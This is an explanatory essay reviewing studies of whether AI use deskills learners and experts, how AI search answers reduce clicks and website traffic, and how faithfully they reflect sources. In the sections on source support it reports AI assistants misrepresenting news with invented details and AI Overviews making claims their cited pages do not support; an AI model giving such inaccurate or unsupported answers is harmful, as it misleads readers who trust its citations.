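Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested whether using AI keeps pupils from gaining skills at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part, and PsyPost reports that the four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. Some pupils practised with their textbooks and notes. Others used either GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

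Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on an exam without AI. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, their own much larger study. If the control group had averaged 60 on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. GPT Tutor's hints prevented most of this loss, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that pupils with hints didn't clearly learn more than pupils with a textbook.

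The trial made the right comparison for testing whether pupils failed to gain skills, because the tools were assigned at random and everyone took the exam without them. But it covered only one school and one subject, and it used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A better model would help a pupil who reads its explanations, but probably not one who copies its answers.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with 52 programmers, most of them junior. The programmers had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution on request. After up to 35 minutes of work, everyone took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about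 15 percentage points rather than 17.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging, or finding and fixing errors. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI got better at this because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. People who supervise AI-written code need this skill. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so the finding goes against its commercial interest, which makes the finding slightly more credible.

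But 52 people is a small sample, and the quiz came minutes after the task. The researchers also paid a flat fee and told people to work as fast as possible, which made it sensible to let the chatbot write the code. Workers under a deadline have the same incentive. Keeping people away from AI is also hard. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work alone used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings.

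### Giving up sooner

AI might also make people less willing to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could use GPT-5, preloaded with the solutions, in a sidebar for the first 12, then lost access without warning. On the last three, this group got 57% right and skipped 20%, while the control group got 74% right and skipped 11%.

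This experiment had a serious flaw in how it excluded people. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by asking the AI. This rule and an attention check excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who couldn't do fractions at all.

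The second experiment tested participants before giving them access to the AI, and used the results to decide whom to exclude. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap was smaller: those who had used AI got 71% of the questions right, compared with 77% in the control group. The difference in skipped questions (10% against 7%) was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment tested reading comprehension, with 168 people remaining after exclusions. Those who had used AI got 76% right, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1%.

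Adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so this is not deskilling in any ordinary sense. The control group had just practised without help and had seen the correct solution after each mistake, so it may simply have been better prepared for the last few problems. Pay didn't depend on right answers, so participants lost no money by skipping problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have watched AI finish a task in seconds start to feel that working without it takes more effort. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They measured performance only immediately afterwards, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

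How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later got 65% right on their own. People who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as the control group. The programmers showed a similar pattern. Four who left all the coding to AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two who had AI write the code and then asked it questions about the code averaged 86%. Four others kept asking the AI to fix or check their code, and they were the slowest group and had the lowest quiz average, 24%.

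These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with. But Liu and colleagues found that people who later asked for answers had done about as well on the first test as those who later asked for hints, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the whole gap in their experiment.

### Essays and brain recordings

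*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, is more famous than any of these experiments but is much weaker evidence. In it, 54 people wrote essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG). Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 wrote without tools. After three sessions, 18 of the 54 returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

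Kosmyna and colleagues reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) adds that these users remained less engaged when they later wrote without the tool. Kosmyna's team called the accumulated effects "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. They also find that the MIT team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without properly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for their number. With so many tests, some striking results will appear by chance. The MIT paper also describes one result from the fourth session in opposite ways in two places. Weaker connectivity could reflect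 shifts in attention or lower motivation rather than less thinking.

The results on quoting are easier to interpret, because people naturally remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they pasted. That difference in memory is weak evidence about whether they can still write. Stanković and colleagues also note that search-engine users quoted their essays about as well as people who had used no tools. If delegating more work always created more cognitive debt, the search-engine users should have done worse. The study doesn't show that anyone became a worse writer, so it isn't good evidence that people lose skills or fail to gain them.

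Some software researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its own software, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. A team could lose this understanding even if each programmer stayed as skilled as before, because nobody had read enough of the code to know how it fits together.

### Trials in which AI helped people learn

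*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students learned more with an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use AI. Everyone then took a test without it, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's average of 56.3%.

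A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, or about four-tenths of a question on a ten-question test. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The first test's result is also a little uncertain, because some students broke the rules. When Contractor and Reyes excluded those who admitted it, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. A gain of 0.28 would move an average student ahead of about 61% of the control group. Nobody broke the rules on the later test. Graders also rated the AI group's unaided essays somewhat higher than the control group's.

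The students mostly used ChatGPT to explain concepts, and they spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, 9% as having it do the work, and most of the rest as doing both. The 9%, only a handful of students, handed in essays that graders rated far above the control group's, but their advantage was gone by the following week, when they had to write alone.

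AI has also compared well with good teaching. In a randomised trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues, physics undergraduates made larger immediate gains with a specially designed AI tutor than in active-learning classes. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* compares this result with the Turkish one and concludes that neither supports a universal claim about AI tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports immediate successes from a trial on a mathematics platform in British classrooms, but says that measuring lasting effects will need a different approach.

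Written explanations can help too. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an earlier experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics help from ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's help and help written by human tutors was not statistically significant.

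Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. They compare their own immediate result with the 0.29 that researchers have found for structured human tutoring. The average is encouraging, but the experiments were quite different. Many tested specially built tutors rather than the chatbots students normally use, some compared AI with another form of help, and some let students decide how long to study.

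A meta-analysis of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no reliable differences in effect by subject, how long students studied with AI, or model version. These factors may not matter, or there may have been too few comparable studies to detect a difference. The meaning of such an average also depends on whether students still had AI when researchers measured their performance. If they did, the average partly reflects results like the invented expert's 90, which doesn't measure what she could do alone.

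### What students do with the time they save

The Middlebury students had a fixed amount of time and used nearly all of it, whereas students working at home can stop as soon as they have entered the answer. Rismanchian and colleagues studied this using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and moving a graph on the screen.

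After ChatGPT's release, the time that college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% over eleven quarters, relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, and did not detectably change for ten- and eleven-year-olds. In a separate set of placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. If they had become quicker at mathematics, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

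The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers that students gave under supervision to randomly chosen questions testing what they had retained. The odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. This estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. For a student who would previously have got 60% right, a 25% fall in the odds would mean getting about 53% right. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

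Nobody observed which students used AI, and the study did not assign it at random, so the decline could have other causes. Weaker reading could explain why students did worse on word problems than on graphs, but not why they did better on the same kind of problem when unsupervised. Copying from a chatbot explains both results and the shorter study times, so it is the most likely cause of at least part of the decline.

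These results are compatible with the gains at Middlebury. AI could help students learn more per minute but less overall, because they study for fewer minutes. If learning rose in proportion to time, a student who cut her study time by 26.9% would have to learn about 37% more per minute to learn as much as before. Contractor and Reyes say their findings don't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

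Newcomers may be affected more than people who formed their habits before AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on training in elite skills, found that practice style changed between cohorts in a way consistent with AI help. Adoption of AI by established users did not explain the change. The paper does not claim that AI caused it, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI affected learning a skill more than keeping it.

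### Doctors who already had the skill

Evidence of deskilling among experts is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors who have used AI become worse at working without it. That study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, looked at colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The software detects patterns in images and is not a chatbot, but the study is the nearest thing to a test of Vallor's worry about experts who stop practising.

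The study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies they performed without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the procedures from the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those from the three months after. The Hospitalist reports that patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not after its introduction, so doctors couldn't have kept the easier cases for themselves or given them to the software.

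The patients seen before and after AI arrived might still have differed in ways that affect detection. The odds of finding an adenoma, for example, were 3.6 times higher in patients aged 60 or over than in younger ones, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds after AI arrived, but they had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The decline was also greater at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, but an unusually good three months is often followed by a more ordinary three months, with or without AI.

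Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after using AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after they stopped. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

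The Norwegian results make a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors, though they don't rule out a smaller one. However, these doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and the researchers suggest that some may not have wanted to use it effectively. A doctor who ignores the software keeps practising the old skill, so she would have no reason to lose it.

Timing may also explain part of the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, and cite evidence that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on. If so, the Polish doctors may have picked up a habit of waiting for the software to mark things, which they could have dropped. Even a temporary habit could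 harm patients if it led doctors to miss adenomas.

The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors bear on whether AI keeps people from gaining skills. On average, their last phase came about 17 months after their first, so they should have been improving anyway. The study had no similar trainees who never used AI, so it can't rule out that these doctors would have improved more without it. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but it is based on past records of only six doctors.

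### Braverman and the machinist

The idea of deskilling is older than AI. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, gave the best-known account in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers in capitalist firms separate the planning of work from its execution. They study what skilled workers know, move that knowledge into an office, and leave the workers with simpler tasks. This saves money, because the firm no longer pays a skilled person's wage for every part of the job. It also gives managers more control, because workers who don't understand the whole process can't easily argue about how long it should take.

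One of his examples was the machine tool that follows a program. A machinist used to decide how to cut each piece of metal. With the new machines, someone in an office could write the instructions, and the machinist loaded the metal and watched.

A teacher who delivers lessons planned by software is in a similar position to the machinist. Chen (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, examined two widely used AI systems for teachers and concluded that they often put efficiency ahead of teachers' control over knowledge, and might encourage bad habits. Chen analysed the products but did not measure whether any teacher had become less skilled.

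Braverman was mainly describing jobs, and a job can come to need less skill without anyone losing skill. A firm might replace its machinists with cheaper workers, for example, and the machinists would still have their skills. The studies of pupils and doctors measure what people can do, so they neither confirm nor refute his account. He also thought managers imposed the change, whereas people often start using AI without pressure from a boss. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, a third of the control group used AI even though the researchers had told them not to.

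Sociologists objected that Braverman paid too little attention to workers' resistance and to new kinds of skilled work. Shen and Tamkin are similarly hopeful, describing automation as a move from performing tasks to supervising them. Accounting software, for instance, let professionals spend less time on calculations and more on tax strategy. But in their own experiment, the programmers who used AI were worst at debugging, a skill that supervision requires.

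Results from other workplaces are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unassisted work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. They also cite evidence that customer-support agents learned from AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not once they lost access to it. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. These consultants had no earlier skill to lose, so the drop in their performance was not deskilling.

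Braverman's account is most useful for examining who gains control. In the factories he described, managers acquired the knowledge that workers lost. If a firm's junior programmers never learn to debug, its managers don't acquire that skill either. The firm has to rely on the AI supplier, so its managers may end up almost as dependent on it as their staff are.

### Which skills, for whom, and for how long

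The best evidence is about learners who let AI solve their practice problems. It is strongest for mathematics and programming, where people seem to learn a lot from getting stuck and finding their own mistakes. AI often helps students learn about an unfamiliar subject, because they can ask for another explanation when the first one makes no sense. Experts seem to be at less risk, but we have too few studies of them to be confident, and both colonoscopy studies concern visual skill rather than reasoning.

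Nobody has spent several years following learners who were assigned to use or avoid AI. Most of the experiments tested people within an hour, though Contractor and Reyes waited a week. A small loss could fade once someone has to do the task at work, or it could grow if each missed lesson makes the next one harder. Liu and colleagues give fractions as an example of how a loss could grow, since a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. It matters less if a programmer forgets a package she needed once.

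Design can make a real difference. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly varied how learners used the same AI tool. Steering learners away from having it do the work raised later test scores in four of them:

- A tutor that withheld answers raised them by 0.18 standard deviations in the Turkish trial, compared with the unrestricted chatbot.
- Requiring pupils to take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14.
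- Written guidance raised them by 0.22 in one experiment, but in another it only reduced the pasting of questions.
- A set sequence of prompts raised them by 0.78.

In the sixth experiment, a tutor with built-in support for learning did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. These results suggest that a better product can help, but that a school could also get some of the benefit by asking pupils to take notes.

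Pupils with a tutor that gives only hints can open another chatbot in the next tab, so Liu and colleagues expect such measures to help only at the margins. On ALEKS, the signs of copying disappeared when someone supervised the students. A school that wants the benefits of a hint-only tutor may therefore also need to give pupils time to practise in class, where the teacher can see which tool they are using. Adults who learn at work rarely have anyone to supervise them. Their employers could set aside time for supervised practice, but they would be paying for skills whose absence they may not notice until the AI makes a mistake that nobody on the staff can find.

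## When an AI answer replaces the search for sources

People get some practice at judging evidence whenever they look something up and compare what they find, and they can lose that practice when an answer engine does the comparing for them. The engine can also affect people who never use it, because many websites need visitors to survive and may close if too many readers stop at the AI's answer.

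### Links and answers, step by step

Suppose the woman who is curious about the 1911 mill fire searches the web and gets a list of links. She opens the mill company's centenary history, which blames a careless worker, and then the local society's article, which says nobody ever established the cause. She can see that the accounts disagree and that the company had a motive for blaming a worker. If she uses an answer engine instead, a model processes both pages and she reads the paragraph it generates.

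| | List of links | Answer engine |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms | She writes them, and changes them after seeing the results | Software may write several queries that she never sees |
| Choice of sources | Software ranks the pages, and she decides which to open | Software selects the passages that the model will use |
| Disagreement | She notices it if she opens both pages | The model may report it, pick one side or leave it out |
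| What she reads | Whole pages, often with authors and dates | A paragraph or two, usually with a few links |
| What she can check | Who wrote each page and what evidence it gives | Whether a linked page supports a sentence |

An answer engine lets the company that runs it decide what to read and how to weigh conflicting accounts. The woman can take back both decisions by opening the links, but if the answer leaves out the disagreement, she has no particular reason to. On a phone, an AI Overview may show no sources until she taps "Show more".

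Google also decides which searches get an AI answer. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025 across 243 countries. The share of Covid searches that produced an AI answer rose from about 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Since the searches were identical, the change must have come from Google. Aral and colleagues link it to Donald Trump's reversal of US policy on Covid misinformation, but Google was expanding AI answers on most other subjects too, so the timing is weak evidence of a political motive. The AI answers about Covid displayed references only half the time, compared with 92% for other subjects.

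Researchers disagree about whether the software chooses good sources. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers cited more low-credibility sites than ordinary results did, whereas *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found the opposite. The later audit scored each website individually instead of sorting sites into broad categories, and it used trending US searches from March and April 2026. Google may have improved, or the findings may differ because the researchers measured credibility differently. Aral's team also found that AI answers linked less often to sites with few visitors, which could make a local history society's work harder to find even when it is credible.

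### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data from 900 US adults who let researchers record their web activity in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

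These percentages cover different mixes of searches, because Google adds summaries to some kinds of searches more often than others. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types the name of a newspaper probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how tall giraffes are may only want a number.

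In a later Pew study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) accounted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits, and the difference in clicks remained. They don't claim that the summaries caused the difference. They had to rerun the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

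An experiment gives better evidence of cause. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the US to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden, so the overviews reduced clicks by about 38%. On searches that didn't trigger one, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. A later abstract by Agarwal (2026) reports a reduction of 39.8%.

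The participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer and browsed a lot, so the figure may differ for people on phones. The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. So many people in this group dropped out or found ways around the redirection that their results are hard to interpret, though those who stayed clicked on far fewer websites.

Hiding the overviews had no measurable effect on how easy people found it to get information or how they rated the results. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) lists another experiment, by Wang and colleagues, whose title also reports fewer referrals to publishers and no better experience for users. But a survey after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. Aral and colleagues cite two experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people took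 to complete a task. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

Readers don't always lose something by not clicking through to a source. They don't need to visit a website to learn one number about giraffes, for example. Even without an AI summary, people in Pew's study clicked on a result in only 15% of visits. Most people probably never had the habit of opening two pages and comparing them. AI answers can't have taken that habit away from them, but may discourage the minority who did have it.

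### Whether the sources support the answer

People who read an AI answer without opening its sources have to trust that it matches them. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that the journalists found that 45% of the answers misrepresented the news and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

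The 20% figure is more useful for judging how often an answer is badly wrong, because a missing or misleading source doesn't make a sentence false. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, and the foreword to the full EBU and BBC report includes a call for more control over how AI assistants use their content. But the journalists know their own stories well, so they are good judges of whether an assistant has distorted them. The results were somewhat better than in an earlier BBC test, and AI companies have since released much stronger models, so the percentages best describe AI assistants as they were in 2025.

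*Measuring Google AI Overviews* provides more recent figures, though for one product and for searches of all kinds. The researchers split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages that the overview cited. The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of all claims and didn't address another 7.0%. Some of the claims counted as unaddressed may have had support in text that the researchers' software couldn't retrieve.

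This compares well with older audits. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 study of several models with web access in which the sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of statements. Even for a leading system, about 30% of individual claims lacked support. But the studies asked different questions and judged support differently, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to better technology.

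The audit of AI Overviews found little relationship between a source's quality and how faithfully the overview used it, so citing more credible websites would not fix the problem. A faithful answer can also be wrong. An overview that accurately repeated the mill company's story about the careless worker would pass this kind of audit.

Citations can also make people less careful. In a large experiment that Aral and colleagues describe, adding references to AI search results made people trust them more, even when the references were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education. Similarly, the dermatologists tended to give up correct answers when CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong ones.

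### What people learn from a summary

The marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from AI summaries with learning from web searches in seven experiments, with 10,462 people in total. According to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), the results supported their theory that people risk learning less deeply from a summary, even when it contains the same core facts as the search results. They think this is because the summary spares people the work of finding and combining sources.

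Melumad and Yun also examined the advice people wrote about what they had learned. In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators read this advice without knowing how the writers had researched the subject. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the evaluators rated the advice from people who had used AI as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Melumad and Yun conclude that AI summaries may be less useful than web search for learning how to do something.

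PsyPost points out that participants received the same pay however good their advice was. A summary makes it easy to stop early, and people with nothing at stake have little reason to continue. People about to spend their own money on the subject might read further with either tool. Poor advice is also only indirect evidence of shallow knowledge, since someone who understands a subject may still write about it lazily.

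The Middlebury students did learn more with AI, but they also spent more of their time reading and searching. Many of them used AI in addition to searching for sources, whereas Melumad and Yun tested what happens when a summary replaces the search.

### What readers gain

Many people who read an AI answer would otherwise have read nothing. The woman's neighbour would never open the local society's article, but he might ask his phone about the fire while walking past the mill. A reader who can't follow an English article can get an explanation in Tagalog, or in simpler English, and ask what an inquest is without feeling foolish. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews were available in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 a year later. But the broadcasters found problems in every language they tested, so readers in other languages also need a way to check the answers.

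An answer engine can also draw on more sources than most people would open. In the Pew Research Center data, 88% of AI summaries cited at least three sources, while most visits to a results page ended without a click on any result.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a test *The Washington Post* ran in its own search tool in October and November 2024, before releasing AI answers to the public. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results for 37,561 readers, some of whom saw an AI answer above the usual list of articles. Those who saw AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search than the other readers but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall.

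Readers with AI answers also encountered a wider range of topics and had more topics in common with one another. Of these readers, 55% came across at least one of the most widely read topics, compared with 37% of the control group. These results count an answer as read as soon as it appears on the screen. When only opened articles are counted, the shares were 35% for readers with AI answers and 37% for the control group, and individual readers' choices were not detectably more varied. Across the whole audience, however, people with AI answers opened articles on less popular topics.

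The experiment shows that an AI answer can lead people to ask more questions without stopping them from reading. But every search stayed inside the newspaper's own archive, so the *Post* gained from the extra questions. When people search on Google, further questions may keep them on Google. Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews didn't change how often people searched, so there were no extra searches to make up for the lost clicks.

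### What happens to the websites

Publishers turn visits into advertising income and subscriptions, which pay for reporting. Wikipedia also benefits from visits, because some readers correct errors they notice. Someone who reads the same error in an AI Overview can't edit the overview and may never see the article. If nobody corrects the article, the software will retrieve the error again for the next person.

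Wikipedia's traffic is public, which makes it a good place to measure how AI answers affect visits to sources. Google added AI Overviews to ordinary search in the US in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) therefore compares about half a million English articles with German articles on the same subjects, and does the same with French.

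| Average monthly visits from search engines, per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles kept 84.3% of their search traffic, while German articles kept 89.2%. English traffic was therefore about 5.5% lower than if it had followed the German pattern (84.3 / 89.2 ≈ 0.945), and the French comparison gives 4.8%. The researchers estimate the difference at roughly 100 million fewer visits a month.

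The German edition lost visitors too, so most of the fall in English traffic had other causes, such as the time of year. But the comparison can't detect losses that affected every language, and some Germans may have been asking ChatGPT instead of searching. It also understates the effect on people who saw an overview, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US and many searches there produced no overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites the same researchers' earlier estimate of about 15%, which the October 2026 version of their paper replaces with these lower figures. The data end in 2024, before the overviews reached most countries.

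Publishers report much larger losses. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* says that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, which led the company to cut 21% of its staff. That decline started seven months before the release of ChatGPT and two years before AI Overviews, so AI can't explain all of it. Vox Media, which began selling parts of its business in May 2026, also blamed a collapse in search traffic. Publishers with the largest losses are the most likely to make the news, so these two may not be typical.

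*Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a more typical figure from a survey of premium publishers in the trade association Digital Content Next. Their traffic from Google Search was down by a median of 10% on the previous year over eight weeks in mid-2025, and about twice as many reported a decline as a gain. The survey didn't separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of other changes, such as new ranking rules or less interest in the news, but the browser experiment shows that overviews do reduce clicks.

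That reduction costs publishers money. At least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited carried display advertising, which earns nothing from people who don't visit the page. Google's income is better protected, because its sponsored links still appear on pages with overviews, and people in the experiment clicked on them as often as before.

The evidence about volunteers is thinner. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study which found that, after ChatGPT's release, Wikipedia articles resembling its output lost more readers than other articles did. There were weaker signs that people also edited them less. Other researchers found that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. But Google's AI Overviews seem to have increased the number of comments and commenters on Reddit. They often cite Reddit, even for searches in which it doesn't usually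 rank near the top, so a site may gain if the overviews make it more visible.

It is hard to say that an AI answer has dispossessed a reader of anything while she can still scroll down to the links. But if many people save a little time by reading only the answer, local newspapers and other sources may be left with too little money or labour to keep going. People who still want to check a claim would then lose the ability to do so, even if they had never used an answer engine. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening on a large scale, but falling traffic makes it more likely.

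### Letting publishers opt out

Until 2026, publishers had no good way to stay in Google's ordinary results while keeping their pages out of its AI answers. On June 3, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to offer one. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) lets publishers withhold their pages from AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's other generative AI products, and from the training of its models. Google may not rank them lower in ordinary results for doing so. It must also take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately and link to them, and must give publishers data on how people engage with their content in AI answers. The CMA gave Google nine months to make all the changes.

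By early June, Google had begun to let publishers opt out of its AI search features, but it had not yet released the click data they needed to decide whether to do so (Southern, 2026, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*). It extended the option to the rest of the world on August 31 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*). Publishers must opt out of all these features or none. Google has until March 3, 2027, to offer controls for individual pages.

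Few publishers seem eager to be the first to test Google's AI opt-out. In *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, Abu-Fadel (2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the website Trusted Reviews, as saying that "everyone is holding off". Google had until December 3 to give UK publishers figures for clicks from its AI features and hadn't said whether publishers elsewhere would get them.

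Better data won't solve the main problem with opting out, which is that a publisher removes only its own pages, and the overview can still appear with information from other sources. The publisher then loses its citation without necessarily recovering its readers. Agarwal and Sen measured the effect of removing the whole overview, which no single publisher can do. Opting out is likely to work best for publishers with information nobody else has, or for large groups that act together. The CMA hopes the threat of withdrawal will help publishers negotiate payment from Google, but the threat is weak if a rival has covered the same story.

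The European Commission may demand more from Google. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due by August 28. France was one of the few countries without AI Overviews until Google launched them there on July 22. By the end of October, five French publishers' groups had submitted evidence from the launch to an EU investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of Google's annual revenue, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

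These measures mostly return power to publishers, whose interests can differ from those of readers. If the local history society opted out, an AI answer about the fire might rely entirely on the mill company's account. Aral and colleagues propose changes that would help readers more directly, such as linking each claim to the passage that supports it and marking claims where good sources disagree. A note that the cause of the fire was disputed would give the woman a reason to open both pages.

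## How AI enters the making and keeping of historical records

An answer engine can report that people disagree about the mill fire only if people wrote down and kept both accounts. Generative AI can produce convincing imitations of such records, and the companies that train it are straining some of the archives that hold the real ones.

### Where silences enter history

Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the Past*, argued that power shapes history long before a historian starts writing. The Haitian anthropologist used the word silence for something people do to a fact or a person, "as a silencer silences a gun". He identified four moments at which silences enter:

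1. People make sources, and record some things but not others. Overseers on Caribbean plantations often didn't register a birth if they expected the baby to die.
2. Institutions assemble archives, and decide what to collect and how to arrange it.
3. Writers retrieve facts from archives to build narratives, and leave many of them unused.
4. People decide in retrospect which events mattered.

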